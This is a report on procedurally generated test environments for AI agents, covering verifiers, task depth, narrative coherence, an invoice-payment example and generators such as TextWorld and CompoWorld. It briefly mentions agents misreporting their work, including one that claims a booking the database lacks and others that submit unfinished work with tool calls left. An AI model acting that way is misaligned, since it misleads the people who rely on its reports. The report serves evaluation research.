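# Variety and coherence in procedurally generated test environments for AI agents

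## What are generated test environments, and what makes one coherent?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by calling tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Developers test agents by giving them tasks in simulated settings, such as a copy of an office's email, files and payment system, and then checking what has changed. People write some of these settings by hand. Programs assemble others from reusable parts, which produces thousands of different tests for little money. However, the assembled parts often have no common history, so a fact the agent learns in one place seldom matters in another, whereas in a real office it often does. Assembled tests might therefore underestimate how well agents reason through long tasks, though the evidence could also limit or contradict this hypothesis.

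### The parts of a test

The environment is the simulated setting in which the agent acts. It includes a state, the actions available to the agent and what the agent can observe. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, describe it as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of acting on incomplete information. At each step, the agent's action leads to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action. The agent then receives an observation that shows only part of the new state. For example, an agent with the inbox open cannot see the calendar. The agent therefore has to base each action on its whole history of observations and actions, and a line it read forty steps earlier can decide the outcome.

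A task adds an instruction and a test of success to an environment. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people in the industry for the research institute Epoch AI, give an example in which the environment is a copy of the Airbnb website and one task is to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates. An environment like this can support hundreds of tasks.

The verifier, which practitioners often call a grader, is the program or judge that decides whether the agent completed the task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, where success depends on whether the database contains a reservation. In *AGIBenchmark*, a set of 24 simulated everyday, business and technical tasks, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) mention another problem, an agent submitting a refund twice. Builders also keep a reference solution, a known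 sequence of actions that completes the task. Running it shows that the task is solvable and that the verifier accepts a correct answer. If a strong model fails every one of many attempts, Anthropic advises suspecting the task first.

A test also has a step budget, the number of actions an agent may take before the test ends. It can matter as much as the instruction, since an agent that explores under a tight budget may run out of actions before it finishes. But an agent may not use all of a generous budget. In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) chained business activities into larger and larger workflows. They found that as the workflows grew, agents more often submitted failed work with much of it undone and tool calls remaining.

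Long-horizon reasoning means choosing well over many dependent steps, using information met much earlier. The number of steps an agent takes does not measure this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes in which only two actions, renaming an account and messaging the wrong person, changed anything outside the agent. It calls a task long-horizon when the outcome materially depends on retaining state, maintaining dependencies or recovering across repeated interactions. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) measures a task's length by the smallest number of effective actions an ideal agent would need, so failing fifty times at one simple sub-task does not make a task long.

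Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, separate work from depth in terminal tasks, where an agent types commands and can send many in one turn. Work is the number of operations the task takes when the agent already knows everything about the environment. Depth is the smallest number of turns within which a single strategy can finish the task from every starting state the agent might be in. The agent cannot tell these states apart before it acts, because they differ only in details such as file contents or software versions. Renaming a thousand files is a lot of work but has a depth of one, while repairing a server is deep if every error message points to the next fault.

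To estimate depth, they told agents they had a limited number of turns, stopped them at that limit, and recorded the smallest limit at which each task still passed. They audited 734 tasks from six existing collections. Of the automatically generated tasks that agents solved, 94% passed within three turns. The estimate depends on the two models used and covers only terminal tasks, but it is a clear warning that a generated task can look long yet require very little sequential decision-making. Long-horizon reasoning also involves more than depth, because an agent with a short memory can complete a chain of any depth if each step needs only the previous step's output.

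### Why builders generate

A hand-authored suite is a set of test tasks written by people. *AutoGym* (2026) credits such suites, including WebArena (working copies of websites) and OSWorld (a full desktop computer), with setting the standard for realism and automated checking. But it argues that their tasks are fixed once written, stop distinguishing between models as the models improve, and are expensive to extend.

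Procedural generation means making environments with a program that uses rules, random choices or a language model, instead of writing each one by hand. *TRACE* (2026) uses a formal definition in which a generator takes a random number, called the seed, and returns a task, its starting state, the rules for how that state changes and the success criteria. Each generated environment or task is called a variant. This report is about composable generators, which build variants by combining reusable parts such as rooms, apps, rules and records.

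The most obvious attraction of generated environments is their lower cost. *Tev* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) reports that long hand-written tasks take weeks of expert effort each and exist only in collections of tens to a few hundred. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that AI companies usually pay $200 to $2,000 for a task. *EnactToM* (2026) reports that generating a task by machine costs $0.74, or $9.70 per task kept, because its filters reject most candidates. *AutoDataBench* (2026) gives a similar figure of about $12, and about four hours of running time, for one usable task from the model kimi-k3. These sums are not strictly comparable, since a market price includes wages and profit and the machine figures cover little beyond computing, but the gap is too wide for that difference to explain.

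Freshness is another reason to generate test environments. El Filali and Bedar (2026) write in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that a score on a public ranking holds only while the benchmark is unsaturated and uncontaminated. Once the answers are in training data, a model may remember them. A generator can produce a new variant from a new seed after training has ended. However, a model that has seen enough variants may still learn the template behind them, so a new seed protects better against memorised answers than against familiar patterns.

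Generating environments also gives researchers more control. A program can reproduce an environment exactly and change one thing about it, an advantage that *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) stresses, whereas two hand-written tasks usually differ in many ways. Hu and colleagues use one setting to increase the amount of data the agent must read, join and write, and others to fix how many stages it must get right, and in what order, before any output can be correct.

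Most of the demand, though, comes from training. An employee of a firm that sells environments told Barber and Denain that requests for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, outnumber requests for tests by perhaps ten or twenty to one. Training needs many tasks at the right difficulty, because a model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes. Large collections have tended to consist of short tasks. Hu and colleagues ran one model through five earlier collections, of between 1,700 and 50,000 tasks each, and its median attempt took two minutes or less. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* describes the choice between hand-crafting and procedural generation as a trade-off between quality and quantity, in which the generated tasks are less varied and less informative. Mechanize makes such tasks commercially and has an interest in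 the answer, but its criticism is serious, because ten thousand variants may contain only a few different situations.

### Three strands of narrative coherence

Narrative coherence is the degree to which the parts of an environment have consistent facts, are linked by cause and effect, and make sense as one situation. It differs from an agent's coherence, which in *The Horizon Gap* (2026) means that the agent's actions stay consistent with one goal and plan. An environment can be coherent when the agent is not, and vice versa.

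The first part of coherence is consistent facts. *MyPCBench* (2026) simulates the computer of a man named Michael, whose trip to Philadelphia appears in a lodging booking, two bank charges, a calendar block, boarding passes, emails and chat messages. The program writes these records together so that they match. *BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) also aims for consistent facts in its nine simulated organisations. People first draft one master record of each organisation, and a model expands it into hundreds of documents and messages. Human and machine reviewers then send the result back for repair until it is consistent.

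Documents in a test environment must match the underlying facts as well as each other. *OrgForge* (2026) compared company documents that a language model wrote in sequence, with the earlier ones in view, with documents that it wrote separately. Writing in sequence made the documents more consistent about the people and things they named, but could not guarantee that they were faithful to the underlying facts. *OrgForge* calls for an outside record to enforce those facts. If five documents agree on the wrong date and the verifier has the right one, an agent that reads all five carefully will fail. Hu and colleagues use "artifact drift" for the wider fault in which an environment, a task and a verifier each look valid but describe different problems.

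The second strand, causal links, has a longer history in research on computer storytelling. *Neural Story Planning* (2022) follows that research in calling a plot coherent when earlier events or the initial state of the world justify each event. *Narrative Planning* (2014) explains that coherence helps an audience follow events and predict what may come next. An agent can benefit in the same way. For example, if invoices follow orders, an agent that finds an invoice has a reason to look for an order.

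Dependencies in the agent's task are different from causes in the world's past. Builders draw these dependencies as a dependency graph, a diagram of which steps or parts need information or results from which others. When a dependency links two parts of the world, the agent needs a cross-environment clue, which is information found in one room, app, document or episode that is necessary or useful elsewhere. A generator can create these links without a story, for example by hiding a number in the first room that opens a door in the fifth. The task then has real dependencies, even though nobody in that world had a reason to put the number there.

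Such a puzzle lacks the third strand, content that fits what people and models already know about the world. Li and colleagues call the closest quality fidelity and distinguish it from correctness, because a task can run perfectly in a simulator whose workflow resembles nothing in real life. They find that methods for measuring fidelity are still preliminary, while those for correctness are well established. Some tasks depend entirely on the third strand. In *BARC-Bench*, an agent has to arrange meetings about an employee's departure without revealing the resignation in a shared calendar invitation. An agent that knows how offices work can infer that it should keep the resignation private without being given an explicit rule, but that knowledge would not help it in a world of arbitrary tokens and doors.

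### One invoice in three versions

Zhu and colleagues say that people now ask agents, among other things, to match invoices against purchase orders before posting them. Suppose an agent must pay an invoice from a supplier, Harlow Print, and has access to email, documents, chat, a calendar and a payment system. This task could be set in three quite different environments.

| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
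|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Gives amount, account and approval | Asks for payment of the latest invoice under the payments policy | Same as B |
| Amount | In the request | In an email | In an email |
| Approval rule | Not needed | In a document | In a document |
| Bank account | In the request | In the payment system | Out of date in the payment system; a month-old chat mentions a change of bank |
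| Approver | Has already approved | Answers when asked | Away, according to the calendar |

In version A, the other apps hold a newsletter, a chat about football and a dental appointment. Each record is believable by itself, and none contradicts another because they have nothing in common. The first strand is therefore present only trivially, and the second is missing. The agent can complete the task with one payment, so any steps it takes to read the other apps are wasted.

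Version B has a dependency graph. The email gives an amount of €4,200, and the policy requires approval above €2,000 from the finance manager, or from her deputy if she is away. The agent needs both the amount and the policy to know that it must ask for approval, and it needs that approval before it can pay. But the agent can easily tell from the request what information it is missing. It can see that it doesn't have the amount, and because the request mentions a policy, it knows to check the documents.

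Version C keeps the request, the email and the policy, and adds earlier events. A month ago a colleague wrote in the chat that Harlow Print had changed banks, but nobody updated the payment system. The finance manager is on leave until Monday, so the deputy has to approve. An agent that repeats the steps that worked in version B will wait for the absent manager or send €4,200 to the old account.

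Whoever writes the test needs to handle the chat message carefully, because a fraudster would also announce a change of bank details. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise Contributes To Large Scale Business Losses Nationwide* recommends company policies for verifying any change to bank information, and telephoning whoever asks for a payment by email. A sound version C therefore either includes proof that someone checked, such as a note of a call to the supplier, or has a verifier that accepts an agent that stops to ask. Li and colleagues' *BARC-Bench* allows for the second option by counting deferral separately from safe completion and from harm.

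The clues in C help the agent. The calendar explains the manager's silence and, together with the policy, leads to the deputy. The chat explains why the account on the new invoice differs from the stored one, and an agent that overlooks the chat may still catch the mismatch. Version A gives the agent no such second chance, because nothing outside the request is relevant to the payment. But the agent has to notice the clues in C, and nothing in the request points to a month-old conversation. Noticing them is hard in a full-sized workplace. *WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026) rebuilt a pharmaceutical company from donated records, with a history that existed before any task. Some of its employees could see 775 files, while experts selected a median of nine as the material for a single task. An agent may do better in C than its understanding of the request alone would allow, or worse than it did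 in B, depending on whether it finds the few relevant items.

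## How could a generated test misjudge long-horizon reasoning?

The strongest argument for the underestimation hypothesis is that composable generators leave out most of the context people use to get through long pieces of work. A bookkeeper who cannot find a supplier's bank details can look for an old payment, because someone has probably paid the supplier before. She can catch a misreading by checking a second copy of a figure, and she knows unwritten rules from experience of office work. Each omission may only slightly lower an agent's chance of success at any one step, but the losses multiply over a long task, so scores would fall furthest on the tasks meant to measure long-horizon reasoning. An agent that could do a week of real office work might fail a ten-step generated task, and its developers might wrongly conclude that ten steps are too many for it.

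A generated test underestimates an agent if the agent would score higher on coherent tasks with the same steps, in the same order, and the same conditions for success. For example, if an agent scores 60% on the generated tasks and would score 78% on the coherent ones, the test underestimates it by 18 points. For most generators, nobody has built the matching coherent tasks, so researchers have to estimate the score the agent would get on them.

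An error of this kind biases the level of scores, whereas a ranking bias puts agents in the wrong order. Subtracting 18 points from every agent's score would leave the order intact, so a developer could still use the test to choose between two models. But a company deciding whether an agent may pay invoices unsupervised needs the scores themselves to be accurate.

### Lost help, lost demands and faulty tasks

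A test world that loses coherence can lower an agent's scores by removing helpful context. In a coherent world, the same information often appears more than once, one event hints at another, and names have familiar meanings. *VagueBench* (2026) tested embodied agents, which act in physical or simulated surroundings, and removed redundant contextual cues while keeping the instructions valid and executable. Performance fell and execution errors rose. When common-sense background was removed, the agents made fewer wrong plans but more often produced plans too incomplete to work.

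It can also remove demands on the agent, which raises scores. If nothing in one app matters in another, the agent has nothing to connect, remember or revise. Yu, Lan and colleagues (2026) observe in *CrossEnv* that existing generators mostly produce tasks that stay inside one environment. Such tasks leave out work like choosing a restaurant by the flight's arrival time and the hotel's location. They would also miss a failure that *ACCORD* (2026) describes, in which an agent asked to delete a payment card across several apps deleted it in one and never looked in the others. The same agent would pass a test in which only one app stored the card.

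Hua and Lian measured how one such demand, searching, affected agents' performance in their rebuilt pharmaceutical company. Agents met 76.7% of the grading criteria when experts had picked out the relevant files, and 68.0% when they could see everything the employee could see. They reached the necessary evidence for 90.4% of criteria in the small sets but only 72.8% in the full company. Once they reached it, they did about equally well in both. This comparison doesn't test coherence itself, because both sets of files came from the same coherent company. But if a generated task gives the agent only the few relevant records, the agent likewise doesn't have to search for them.

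Faulty tasks usually lower scores for reasons unrelated to the agent's reasoning. Yu and colleagues give the example of a hotel that has one address in a booking service and another in a navigation service, because a program built the two separately. Instructions can also conflict. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) mentions an evaluation whose prompt called for the agent to abstain, while the software running the agent encouraged it to return as much as possible. If one generated task in ten is impossible, an agent that solves 60% of the sound ones will score 54%. Some faults instead raise scores by letting the agent pass through a shortcut. Hand-written tasks have faults too, so only the difference in fault rates biases a comparison between generated and hand-written tasks.

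The likely direction of the bias depends heavily on how strictly one reads "equal logical structure". On a strict reading, both versions of a task must use the same pieces of information from the same places. The coherent version can then demand little extra, so the bias comes mainly from lost help and faults, and the hypothesis is close to true by definition. On a looser reading, the steps must be the same, but the coherent version may keep the input for one of them in a month-old chat, as version C of the Harlow Print task did. Lost demands then count in full, and the bias could go either way. The looser reading is more useful for predicting how an agent will do in a real office, where the inputs are scattered.

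### The arithmetic of ten steps

Suppose a generated task has ten steps, the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and any error ruins the task. If errors are independent, the agent succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

In one coherent world, clues let the agent correct half its errors. The chance of an uncorrected error falls from 5% to 2.5% per step, and the chance of completing all ten steps rises to 0.975¹⁰, or 78%. In another coherent world, the agent has no clues for correcting errors, and each step also requires an earlier clue, which the agent finds 90% of the time. It completes each step with probability 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, and all ten with probability 0.855¹⁰, or 21%. The generated test's score of 60% is therefore 18 points too low for the first world and 39 points too high for the second.

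| Steps | Generated task | Coherent world, half of errors recovered | Coherent world, clue needed at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 88% | 46% |
| 10 | 60% | 78% | 21% |
| 20 | 36% | 60% | 4% |

Most workplaces both provide help and impose demands, and few tasks need a new clue at every step. If the agent recovers from half its errors and two of the ten steps need a clue, it succeeds 63% of the time, so the generated score is slightly too low. If a third step also needs a clue, the success rate falls to 57%, which makes the generated score slightly too high.

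### When the order of agents changes

By the same arithmetic, the generated test can also rank agents wrongly. A rival agent that gets each step right only 94% of the time but finds 98% of the clues loses on the generated task, 54% to 60%, because that task doesn't test the ability to find clues. In the world where every step needs a clue, the rival wins 44% to 21%.

Hints can also help some agents more than others. *The Horizon Gap* reports a comparison of three models in which the weaker GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors, while the strongest model corrected 16.7%. These are old models working without outside clues, but the result suggests that accuracy and recovery may not improve together.

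Elsewhere in machine learning, model rankings have held up better than absolute scores when the test changed. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that researchers made the same size as the standard ImageNet collection but otherwise as different from it as they could. They retrained the main image models of the period on ImageNot, and the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. *SHELF* (2026) ranked 24 embedding models, which turn text into numbers for tasks such as classification, and found that its synthetic test gave a similar order to two collections of real texts.

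For language models, generated tests have reproduced some rankings better than others. *YourBench* (2025) generated new versions of seven subjects from the MMLU exam. The generated questions appeared harder, yet they ranked the models in the same order by average score. But for individual models on individual subjects, the rank correlation was only 0.30. In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025), van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx studied systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. These systems scored higher on machine-written questions than on human ones. The two kinds of question gave fairly similar rankings of retrieval settings but often different rankings of language models, sometimes reversing the order. This may be because the two sets contained different types of question, or because the machine-written questions, which came from GPT-4o, one of the models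 compared, had a style that suited some models.

None of those tests required a model to carry information through a long task. Hua and Lian's test did, and the overall ranking of their three agents stayed the same when the materials changed. But the gap between Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 shrank from 14.2 to 7.7 points in the expert-picked sets, and the best agent changed in three of the eight tasks. Three agents are too few to show that rankings hold when the materials change, and one would expect the gap to shrink if agents differ in how well they search.

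### Where the independence assumption fails

The ten-step calculation assumes that step accuracy is constant and independent across steps, and that the agent never corrects itself. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same model and states both assumptions. Under them, an agent with step accuracy p succeeds half the time on tasks of about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is between 13 and 14 steps at 95% accuracy and about 27 at 97.5%, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

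They then tested the assumptions by giving models a list of words with a number for each, and asking them to keep a running total as new words arrived. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but accuracy declined as the turns went on. To find out why, the researchers edited the conversation to contain more or fewer past mistakes. Even with a flawless history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy. Adding errors lowered it further, because the models became more likely to err after seeing their own errors. Models that reason before answering did not show this effect of past errors. Reasoning agents can still inherit mistakes in other ways. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* points out that a wrong ID or a missing filter may remain in a file that every later step uses.

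Errors cluster in realistic agent work. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people check runs from software engineering and computer use (here, work in a terminal). In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

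If the software-engineering rates held throughout a long run, about 4.8% of steps would be wrong, close to the 5% used in the calculation. If errors were independent at that rate, 61% of ten-step stretches would be free of mistakes, compared with 72% when errors cluster. Average step accuracy therefore doesn't determine the score on a whole task.

Some of this clustering may come from differences between tasks, because a hard task can produce many errors without one causing the next. The same problem affects a dispute over whether agents become more or less likely to fail as a task goes on. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fitted the available results well. Ord abandoned the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after Gus Hamilton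 fitted a more flexible curve and found a declining failure rate for every AI model.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that such curves cannot support that conclusion. Suppose the agent's step accuracy is 100% on half the tasks and 90% on the other half. The average is still 95%, but the agent completes 67% of ten-step tasks. Its failure rate also seems to fall over time, but only because easy tasks make up a growing share of the runs still going.

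Zhao also ran an experiment on chains of arithmetic in which each value depends on the one before. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, attempted 100 chains eight times each, first with 24 steps and then with the same chains extended to 48. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs on the short chains, but in only 573 of 800 on the extended ones. In a follow-up, most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. A second model showed a bigger drop, about half of it due to the lists. These chains are far simpler than agent work, but they suggest that step accuracy measured on short tasks may not carry over to long ones, and that the extra documents in a coherent world could make even the steps that need no clue harder.

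The assumption that clues rescue half of all errors is also uncertain. Rahman and colleagues found that agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. The rate was 72% in software engineering and 19% in computer use, a difference they attribute to feedback from the environment, such as failing tests. These rates describe whole runs rather than single errors, so they cannot directly replace the 50% in the calculation. Feedback such as a failing test also does not depend on narrative coherence. If a generator provides this kind of feedback through its tools, less help is lost than the calculation assumes.

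An agent can also fail in a coherent world that contains the right clue, because it may ignore the clue. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents and found that 72% contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on the evidence. The sample excludes successful runs, including any in which a clue saved the task, so it can't be used to calculate a recovery rate.

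### Other reasons for a difference in scores

A generated suite and a coherent one may give different scores even if coherence has no effect. Task length is the most obvious confound, as the table of 5, 10 and 20 steps shows. In *UltraHorizon*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied length by changing how many hidden rules an agent had to work out about the effects of symbols on a grid. The agent's score, the share of rules it identified, fell from 34.4% with one rule to 5.6% with five. If the rules were independent problems of equal difficulty, that share should have stayed about the same. The researchers attribute the drop to the longer horizon, but several unknown effects on one grid are also harder to tell apart. A fair comparison has to match the number of steps that tasks require rather than the number agents take. Given Zhao's result, it should also match the amount of text.

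Giving both suites the same step budget does not make their scores comparable. Hua and Lian's agents used roughly 10 to 12 more tool calls in the full company than in the small file sets, so a tight limit would have cut off more of the full-company runs. In ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), a collection of 134 tasks that each allow at least 12 hours of work, average scores followed the curve S(t) = Sₘₐₓ / (1 + (tₘᵢ𝒹/t)^β), where t is the time spent, Sₘₐₓ is the highest score the agent would eventually reach, tₘᵢ𝒹 is the time it takes to reach half that score, and β sets how steeply the score rises. If two suites differ only in tₘᵢ𝒹, an agent will therefore score differently on them after an hour, even though it would eventually reach the same score on both.

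A step limit can also affect how models rank. When Luo and colleagues removed theirs, Gemini-2.5-Pro gained about four points in two environments, while Qwen3-235b lost more than six in the third. They suggest Qwen3-235b's score fell because it gave up or became confident too early.

Memorised solutions can make a generated test look too harsh. An agent that remembers answers from a public hand-authored suite will score higher on it than on fresh generated variants, whether or not coherence affects its performance. This effect is hard to separate from the legitimate advantage of familiar meaning, because both come from what the agent learned in training. New hand-authored tasks that no model has seen would remove most of the problem.

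Verifiers may also differ. Yu and colleagues pass a task only if every check succeeds, whereas Luo and colleagues have a model award points for each rule. The agent from the ten-step calculation would score 60% under an all-or-nothing verifier but 95% under one that gives credit for each correct step, provided that later steps can still be right after an error. The choice of verifier alone can create this 35-point gap, which is larger than the 18 points of lost help.

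Yu and colleagues keep only the generated tasks that agents solve at least twice in five attempts. This removes broken tasks, but also the hardest valid ones. Agents will therefore score higher on the remaining tasks than on a hand-authored suite whose builders kept every task they could prove solvable, even if the two sets were equally hard before filtering.

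## How does a composable generator build a task?

How a generator joins the parts of a task determines whether the task loses help, demands or both. Some generators make each action the precondition of the next. Others put the information one app needs in a different app, so the agent has to fetch it. The first method is older and easier to follow, and it has most of the strengths and weaknesses of later generators.

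### Chains of rules

In a text game, the player reads a description of a room, types a command such as "open fridge" and reads what happened. *TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018) presents a program that generates such games for reinforcement learning. The program stores the state of a game as a list of facts, such as "the fridge is in the kitchen", "the apple is in the fridge" and "the fridge is closed". Each action is a rule that removes some facts and adds others. For example, a player can open a container only when they are in the same room, and doing so replaces the fact that the container is closed with the fact that it is open.

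The program lays out the rooms by a random walk over a grid and spreads objects evenly across them. It then builds a quest, a sequence of actions in which each action produces a fact that the next one requires. It can search forward from the starting state, but the number of possible sequences soon becomes unmanageable, so it can also work backward from a chosen ending. For a quest that ends with the player eating an apple, the program puts the player in the kitchen with the apple in hand and works out what could have come before. The apple could have come from a container, so the program creates a fridge and puts the apple inside. The player could have opened the fridge, so the program closes it. This is the game's starting state, and the reference solution is to open the fridge, take the apple and eat it. The program can always complete the chain because it creates any object it lacks.

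A grammar turns the facts into sentences and gives the objects random names. Apart from hinting that a red key opens a red chest, the names don't help the player. In one published game, the player has to carry a tiny grape from a chipped shelf to a dusty bench in a luxurious steam room, for no reason within the game's world. A plain version of the same game uses names such as "stand42" and has the same solution. In these quests, the player's actions are causally linked, but the world has no history, and a researcher can remove the familiar meanings without changing the solution.

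Côté and colleagues acknowledge another limitation, which is that each action in a quest depends only on the one immediately before it, whereas published text adventures often combine several sub-quests. They suggest replacing the chain with a graph of dependent actions. Players still need memory in these games because they do not know the map at the start. For example, a player who finds a locked blue chest has to remember whether there was a blue key in an earlier room.

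Random placement can make even locks and keys unimportant. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) noted in *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* that TextWorld's default locks often had little connection with the routes through the map. So when they built games for Task2Quiz, their method of testing what agents know about a world, they added a step after generation. The program works out which rooms the player can reach, locks 40% of the doors or containers while keeping the game solvable, and scatters decoy keys.

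Larger worlds still did not produce much longer tasks. The average reference solution took 4.2 actions in games with 3 to 5 rooms and 5.8 in games with 16 to 20 rooms, partly because each task has a single target, such as one room or one object, and few targets lie at the end of a long chain. After the tasks, the researchers quizzed the agents about the layout, the keys and the state of the objects, without penalising them for anything they had no chance to observe. GPT-5.1 completed 69% of the tasks but got only 50% of the quiz right. When a task involves only a small part of a world, an agent can complete it without understanding much of the rest.

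### From tool descriptions to services

*CompoWorld* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) builds tasks from office and consumer software services, such as email, a calendar, Reddit or a weather forecast, instead of rooms and keys. The paper presents the system as a way to train models, but each task has a verifier and a reference solution, so the tasks could also serve as a test.

The services begin as public tool descriptions written for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside software. Each description lists the tools and their inputs, but not what data the service holds or how each tool changes it. A coding agent adds these details, starting with the types of record in the service. A calendar event, for example, has a title, a start and an end, and may have a description and a location. The resulting code rejects unknown fields and values of the wrong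 type. The coding agent then writes the code for each tool. The tool for updating calendar events can change a location and return the new record, or return an error if the event does not exist.

The coding agent tests its own code and repairs it until the tests pass. It may have overlooked the same problem in both the code and the tests, so a separate session then writes harder tests from the tool descriptions alone. The system quarantines tools that fail. For tools that depend on outside systems and have no workable local copy, a language model predicts the response and any change to the records. The model handles 7.1% of the tools, and about 10% of the training samples use at least one of these.

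The finished library has 448 services with 10,130 tools. Software development accounts for 22% of the services, and the rest are spread over areas such as productivity, data analysis and marketing. Each test covers only one service, so the tests can check that the calendar stores a date correctly but not that an email about the same event gives the same date. Whoever writes the task has to keep the services consistent with each other.

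### What composition leaves out

To combine several services, Yang and colleagues form what they call a product environment. Its state s is the list of the services' separate states. If the agent takes action a in service i, the probability that the new state is s′ is

T(s′ | s, (i, a)) = Tᵢ(s′ᵢ | sᵢ, a) × ∏ⱼ≠ᵢ 1[s′ⱼ = sⱼ]

The first factor describes how service i behaves on its own. The term 1[s′ⱼ = sⱼ] equals 1 if service j is unchanged and 0 otherwise. The formula multiplies these terms for all the other services, so the probability is zero if any of them changes. An action in one service can therefore never affect another. Information moves between services only when the agent reads it in one and uses it in another.

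In the Harlow Print example, a real payment might trigger a receipt by email and an entry in the finance team's chat. In a product environment, it changes only the payment system. The agent doesn't get a receipt that could alert it to a wrong amount, and it never has to consider who will receive a message as a result of its actions. But some services bundle several functions, such as mail, files and a calendar, and those can affect each other because they share one state.

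The formula does not constrain the starting records. A calendar event can refer to an email that is in the mailbox if both exist before the task begins. A composed environment can therefore have a consistent past, even though its services cannot react to each other once the agent starts work. The next steps of generation determine whether that past is consistent.

### A walk through five services

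By default, Yang and colleagues pick five services (K = 5) for a task and add five more as distractors. The library allows about 1.47 × 10¹¹ different sets of five, and one extra service would add 1.7 billion more, though many of these sets may not support a sensible task. The researchers trained their main model on 3,000 successful runs and 1,000 further tasks.

The program plans each task as a random walk of L visits through the five services, where L varies from 7 to 12. The walk must include every service and cannot visit the same one twice in a row. Because L is larger than the number of services, K, the walk must also return to at least one service, and with the default settings it makes two to seven return visits. Each move from one service to the next becomes an edge in the dependency graph, which means that the next service's input is available only in what the previous one returned.

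A walk of seven visits for the Harlow Print invoice could look like this:

| Visit | Service | What the agent finds or does | What it carries to the next visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Email | Invoice for €4,200 with a supplier number | Supplier number |
| 2 | Payment system | Supplier record, filed under "printing" | Spending category |
| 3 | Documents | Printing above €2,000 needs the finance manager's approval | Name of the approver |
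| 4 | Calendar | The manager is away and has named a deputy | Deputy's name |
| 5 | Chat | The deputy approves, but mentions a corrected invoice | Number of the corrected invoice |
| 6 | Email | Corrected invoice for €4,020 | New amount |
| 7 | Payment system | Pays €4,020 | |

A task like this is far more demanding than version A of the same job, where the request contained everything. Each of the six moves needs a clue from another environment. An office task would rarely need so many, so a composed task may require an agent to connect information more often than ordinary work does.

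The walk also restores the need for return visits, which simple composition would lose. According to Yang and colleagues, an agent has to go back and reread a value when an intervening step has made it out of date. An agent that relied on its first reading of the email in the table would pay €180 too much.

The transition formula limits how realistic this change can be. Nothing the agent does in the chat can alter the mailbox, and no supplier is there to send a new message, so the corrected invoice must have been in the mailbox from the start. An agent that lists all of Harlow Print's emails on its first visit will see both invoices and has no need to go back. Stored data can differ between two visits only if the agent changed it during the first, for example by reserving stock. Otherwise, "out of date" can only mean that the agent has learned of another record it should have used. In a real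 office, colleagues keep changing things while someone works.

Requiring each input to have only one source also removes duplicate information that could help the agent. If the edges are read strictly, the generator has to exclude second copies, such as a supplier number on an old order, because they would let the agent skip a visit to a service. CompoWorld's tasks can therefore depend on many services but lack the redundancy that people rely on when they miss something. If developers used these tasks as a test, the missing redundancy would tend to make scores lower than in a coherent office.

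### Explore, design, probe and submit

The walk specifies which services depend on which, but not the content of the task, such as invoices or meetings. A coding agent running on the model GLM-5.3 turns the walk into a task in four phases. In the explore phase, it tries out an isolated copy of the services to learn what their tools do and how they store data. In the design phase, it invents a scenario that fits the walk, writes the starting records, and drafts the instruction and a list of success criteria.

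It then solves its own task in the probe phase by making the tool calls that the walk requires. The state at the end becomes the reference goal g, and the criteria become checks that a program can run on the final state. Two conditions have to hold:

s₀ → g by actual tool calls, and v(g) = 1

Here s₀ is the starting state and v is the verifier, which returns 1 for success. These are the usual two checks on a reference solution. Every tool the task uses must also work. If something fails, the agent can revise the task a limited number of times. In the submit phase, it finalises the instruction and files.

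The verifier checks only the conditions that matter to the task, so another agent may take a different route or leave unrelated fields in a different state. This is fairer than requiring the same sequence of calls. But a reference solution that works and passes the verifier doesn't prove that the walk is necessary. If the design phase accidentally leaves the supplier number in two places, the solution still passes even though a shorter route exists. The agent that solves the task also built it, so it may not notice that the instruction is unclear to anyone else.

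### A published example

Yang and colleagues include one complete run, in which an agent prepares an anniversary meetup for a software community called Frostbyte. A calendar event leads the agent to an email containing the plan, sent by an organiser named Dara. The agent has to announce how many commemorative pins are in stock, tell confirmed volunteers that their pins are reserved, and check the weather. If the forecast includes snow, the meetup moves online and the volunteers need new invitations.

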